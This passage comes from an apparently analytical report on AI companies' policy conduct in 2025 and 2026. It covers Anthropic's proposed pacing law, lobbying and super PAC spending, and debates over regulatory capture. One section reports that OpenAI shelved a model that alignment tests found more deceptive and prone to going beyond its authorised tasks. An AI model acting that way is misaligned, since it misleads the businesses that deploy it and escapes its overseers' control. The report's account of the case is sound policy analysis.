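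Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law could achieve more than Anthropic's old promise because it would also bind labs that had never promised anything. He now wanted the law to let states go further in most areas, unlike Anthropic's October draft, which included preemption of state law. But Congress has not yet passed such a law, so the joint slowdown that would replace the old promise does not yet exist.

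Without waiting for rivals, Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. This restores a little of the 2023 commitment to pause, but the wait has a fixed length, whereas the 2023 pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the proposed law but called even the standards Anthropic held up as an industry example "woefully inadequate".

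### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

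This decision cost OpenAI more than endorsing an essay, because the company was losing money and had fixed computing costs. It acted without a waiver and without any promise that rivals would also hold back. The decision is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the argument that competition makes it impossible for a single lab to show restraint.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, because businesses do not want an agent that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. No one can say how much revenue the company gave up, since a flawed model might have sold poorly.

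The delay was also short. Shelving one model had not required OpenAI to stop developing the next, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A long pause in training would have set the company back much further and given rivals time to pull ahead. Anthropic decided it could no longer promise to make that kind of pause alone.

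## Lobbying, campaign money and the evidence given to regulators

Announcing a policy position costs a lab almost nothing, so its spending on lobbyists and elections can help show whether it also works for what it asks for in public. US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report every quarter how much they spent, which issues they raised and which offices they contacted, but they do not have to disclose which side they took.

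### Federal lobbying, 2023 to 2026

Most of the figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and most of those for spring 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). For 2025, the OpenAI and Anthropic totals are from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, and the other totals are from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Sources disagree about Anthropic's first year, 2023, for which Tech Edition (2025) reported $280,000 and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gave $210,000.

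| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.26m | $1.7m | nearly $3m | $1.2m |
| Anthropic | $0.21m or $0.28m | $0.72m | $3.1m | $1.97m |
| Google | $12m | $12.1m | $13.1m | $3.57m |
| Microsoft | $9m | $9.5m | $9.4m | $2.69m |
| Meta | $19.3m | $24.2m | $26.3m | $5.99m |

X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025, spent $190,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Totals also vary by source. Raw Story relayed a figure of $16.62m for Google's parent company in 2025, compared with $13.1m in the table.

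Spending kept rising that summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports a total of about $7.5m for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. POGO's count must be broader than the companies' own filings, which add up to only about $4.4m for the second quarter. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9m in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. The labs' interest in antitrust is consistent with Amodei's request in September for a waiver.

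This growth is weak evidence of any particular motive, because the labs were growing even faster. Anthropic's lobbying budget roughly quadrupled in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose at least ninefold by some estimates. Lobbying also costs the labs too little to be a credible signal of their motives. The $1.97m Anthropic spent on it in the second quarter of 2026 equals about 15 minutes of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

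The biggest spenders were often the least open about what they wanted. Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws but said little about it in public. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, accuses Meta of trying to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from child safety and privacy claims. If that is right, Meta sought federal protection from the kind of liability that California imposed in Adam's Law, which Meta helped to negotiate.

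### What the filings name

The law calls for companies to list bill numbers where practicable, and Anthropic does this far more than OpenAI. In its first-quarter filing, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56m on lobbying and named the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip exports, the KIDS Act on online safety, a bill to set up a commission on the future economy, and the annual defence bill. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists 14 bills, including three on chip exports (the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts), two on military AI, three on jobs and the economy, and the GUARD Act, which Anthropic also listed under consumer protection.

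Anthropic's lobbying on the chip bills matches its public statements. But the filings list the Pentagon's purchasing rules, "supply chain risk" and Anthropic's acceptable use policy, all subjects of its dispute with the Trump administration. They also list distillation, the training of a model on a rival's outputs, which is a direct threat to Anthropic's business. The company reported contacts with the Commerce and Treasury departments in the second quarter but not in the first, and Commerce restricted its models in June. Anthropic therefore probably spent part of its record lobbying budget defending its own business, but the filings do not divide spending by issue, so outsiders cannot tell how much.

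ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills that OpenAI named in its early filings, including Senator John Thune's on AI research and accountability and Senator Amy Klobuchar's on deceptive AI in elections. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI reported spending $890,000 and named no bills, only broad subjects such as artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and copyright.

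That quarter, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments, but the filing does not show whether they asked for preemption or discussed AI only in general terms. Anthropic's filings are little clearer, since an entry on AI "legislation, regulations and standards" could cover lobbying for or against almost any AI law.

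Federal filings also leave out lobbying of state governments, where OpenAI concentrated much of its effort in 2026. Curi (2026) reported three hires for state policy that September in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. One had run Amazon's policy work in New York and is the daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer, another was a Republican who had worked for Meta, and the third was a cybersecurity specialist. The hires are modest evidence that OpenAI meant what it said about working through the states, though companies also hire state lobbyists to weaken bills.

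### Super PACs and the midterms

Super PACs spent far more than the labs' lobbyists. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100m in commitments from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. It supports candidates from both parties who favour a national AI framework that would override state rules. Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two super PACs of its own, according to Issue One. By the spring of 2026, large technology companies had put more than $190m into super PACs for the midterms, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight.

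Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20m to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20m in late July. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports the $40m total. Anthropic said the group would support transparency rules and chip export controls, and would oppose overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC. Employees fund it with gifts of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Crypto News Australia's *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics*.

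The two sides opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had written New York's RAISE Act. Public First Action gave $3m to a PAC that backed him, as part of a $10m effort by groups linked to Anthropic. Leading the Future attacked him. He lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. A local primary depends on much besides AI, so the result is poor evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act, but other legislators could read it as a warning.

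Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections and pro-safety groups did well, although AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Anthropic's money can explain only part of the pro-safety groups' success, because Public First Action had spent little of what it had raised as of September. Its spending included about $100,000 on an advertisement for Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois who supports government oversight of AI.

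Anthropic's donations are better evidence of its position than its lobbying. The $40m was the company's own money, more than 11 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, and the group's aims were public. That sum equalled only about five hours of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The donations were a larger political sacrifice than a financial one, because Anthropic was already in conflict with the White House and was paying to oppose one of the administration's main aims in AI policy.

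Anthropic's conduct did not fully match the aims of Public First Action, which it was funding. Its October 2026 draft bill would have overridden state safety laws, which fits those aims only if the draft's safeguards were stronger than the laws it would have replaced. Critics thought the safeguards were weak, and Anthropic later backed away from the preemption wording. The company may have drafted the bill carelessly, or it may have been willing to give up state laws in exchange for federal rules it found easier to accept.

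### Brockman's donations and OpenAI's support for state laws

In September 2026 OpenAI was asking states to "raise the bar" on AI safety while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign to override state laws. In October, The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) reported that he had contributed $25m and had also signed an AI safety accord.

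OpenAI distinguishes Brockman's personal donations from its own spending. The distinction is real, since an executive has his own political views and OpenAI's board did not choose where his money went. But it is less convincing for a co-founder and president than for an ordinary employee, and Brockman weakened it when he told Wired in February 2026 that his political donations served OpenAI's mission.

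A second defence, made by Stan, is that OpenAI's positions are consistent once its request for mandatory federal rules is taken into account. Someone who wanted a single national standard could support matching state laws now and fund efforts to preempt them later. In Stan's reading, OpenAI consistently wants to influence who writes the rules, whichever government adopts them.

The argument for a single standard justifies supporting preemption, but not the choice of candidates. OpenAI wanted Congress to replace state laws with compulsory monitoring, audits and testing. If The Business Index is right that Brockman's money backed candidates who oppose safeguards, those candidates would probably vote for preemption and against the federal rules meant to accompany it. The result would be closer to the 2025 moratorium than to OpenAI's blueprint.

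The campaign against Bores is also hard to reconcile with this defence. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025, a month before lawmakers agreed to soften the RAISE Act. OpenAI then supported the milder version, yet the super PAC continued to oppose Bores, who had written the law. It may have feared that he would push for tougher rules in Congress, as his original bill suggests. That would make sense if its donors wanted to control the content of a national law, which supports Stan's reading over the simpler idea that they only wanted one rulebook.

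None of this proves that OpenAI's September requests were insincere. Leading the Future has several large donors, and Brockman may not have chosen its targets. He may also disagree with Lehane. Whether or not anyone planned it, OpenAI benefited from having ties to both sides. If the industry's candidates had won, they would have counted OpenAI's president among their main supporters. When they did badly, the company could point to the rules it had asked for in September.

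### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to serve their own interests at the public's expense. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about the dangers of AI. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was harming start-ups.

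Amodei answered a week later with a post that highlighted Anthropic's cooperation with the Trump administration, the Washington Examiner noted. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported California's SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He pointed out that the law spared companies with less than $500m in annual revenue, and argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because many of them were its customers.

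Amodei had the better argument about start-ups. SB 53 puts some duties on smaller developers, but only if they train models so large that very few start-ups could afford to. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's role in the states. Many of the state AI bills in 2025 covered subjects unrelated to Anthropic's proposals, such as deepfakes. On SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic had lobbied for weaker enforcement and never asked Newsom to sign the bill. In all of 2024, it spent about as much on federal lobbying as Meta did in 11 days.

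The charge that Anthropic backed regulation to hinder competitors is harder to dismiss when those competitors are large. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Earle that "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors", and Anthropic did favour disclosure rules that it already largely followed. But Carpenter, a scholar of regulation cited by Tran and colleagues, warns that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself prove regulatory capture. A company that believed its safety practices were sensible would also want others to adopt them.

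Capture can also mean too little regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Agenda-setting includes both the kind of warnings about catastrophe that Sacks objected to and warnings that regulation will let China win.

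By that broader definition, Anthropic's October 2026 draft, with its self-certified evaluators, is stronger evidence of capture than SB 53. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that were too strict, but this draft could be criticized as too easy on the company. The same definition applies to the moratorium Sacks supported, because it included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence policy, but the interviews can't establish which companies acted improperly or how. The experts reported what they had seen or suspected, and they spoke before most of the disputes of 2025 and 2026. An expert who sees a lab set the agenda also can't tell whether the lab believes its own warnings.

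### The evidence companies supply

Tran and colleagues found little support in public comments on AI for the idea that labs captured regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. If labs had done this, business submissions should have been unusually full of such information. The study began with 13,698 comments sent to ten federal agencies and kept about a fifth after removing short submissions, duplicates and unusable files. A language model was then used to find every source cited. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources than businesses did. Self-citation was common among all types of commenter, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of it.

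These results concern businesses in general, so they do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic argued more carefully than other companies. Counting sources also does not show whether they support the argument. Comments are only the public part of lobbying, and a company that can explain its position to officials in person has less need to cite sources in writing.

Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues gives another reason not to assume that a company citing little evidence is acting in bad faith. Several studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so a company may expect officials to listen anyway. But Love analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments to reject them, especially those from well-resourced groups. A lab can therefore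 be cited often in the official record and still not get what it asked for.

Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety work, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal for a voluntary federal partnership closely fits this description. Yew and Judge do not measure, though, how often companies intend their safety work to weaken oversight. Safety work can also make regulation easier. SB 53 turned the labs' voluntary frameworks into legal duties, which would have been harder if no lab had written one.

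In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight commitments, which most of them had made in 2023. The researchers used 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid outsiders to find security flaws, and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all scored at least 60%, but Meta was among 11 companies that scored zero on protecting model weights.

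The scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would get no credit, even though it might have good security reasons for keeping quiet. The leading labs' higher scores are still some evidence that their promises were not empty, because those labs had published documents that outsiders could check.

The companies' scores on their voluntary commitments are weaker evidence of what they wanted from government than of whether they kept those commitments. In 2023 the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the promises were meant as a stopgap. OpenAI's top score covers the period up to 31 December 2024. Ten weeks later, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state safety laws without asking for binding federal rules.
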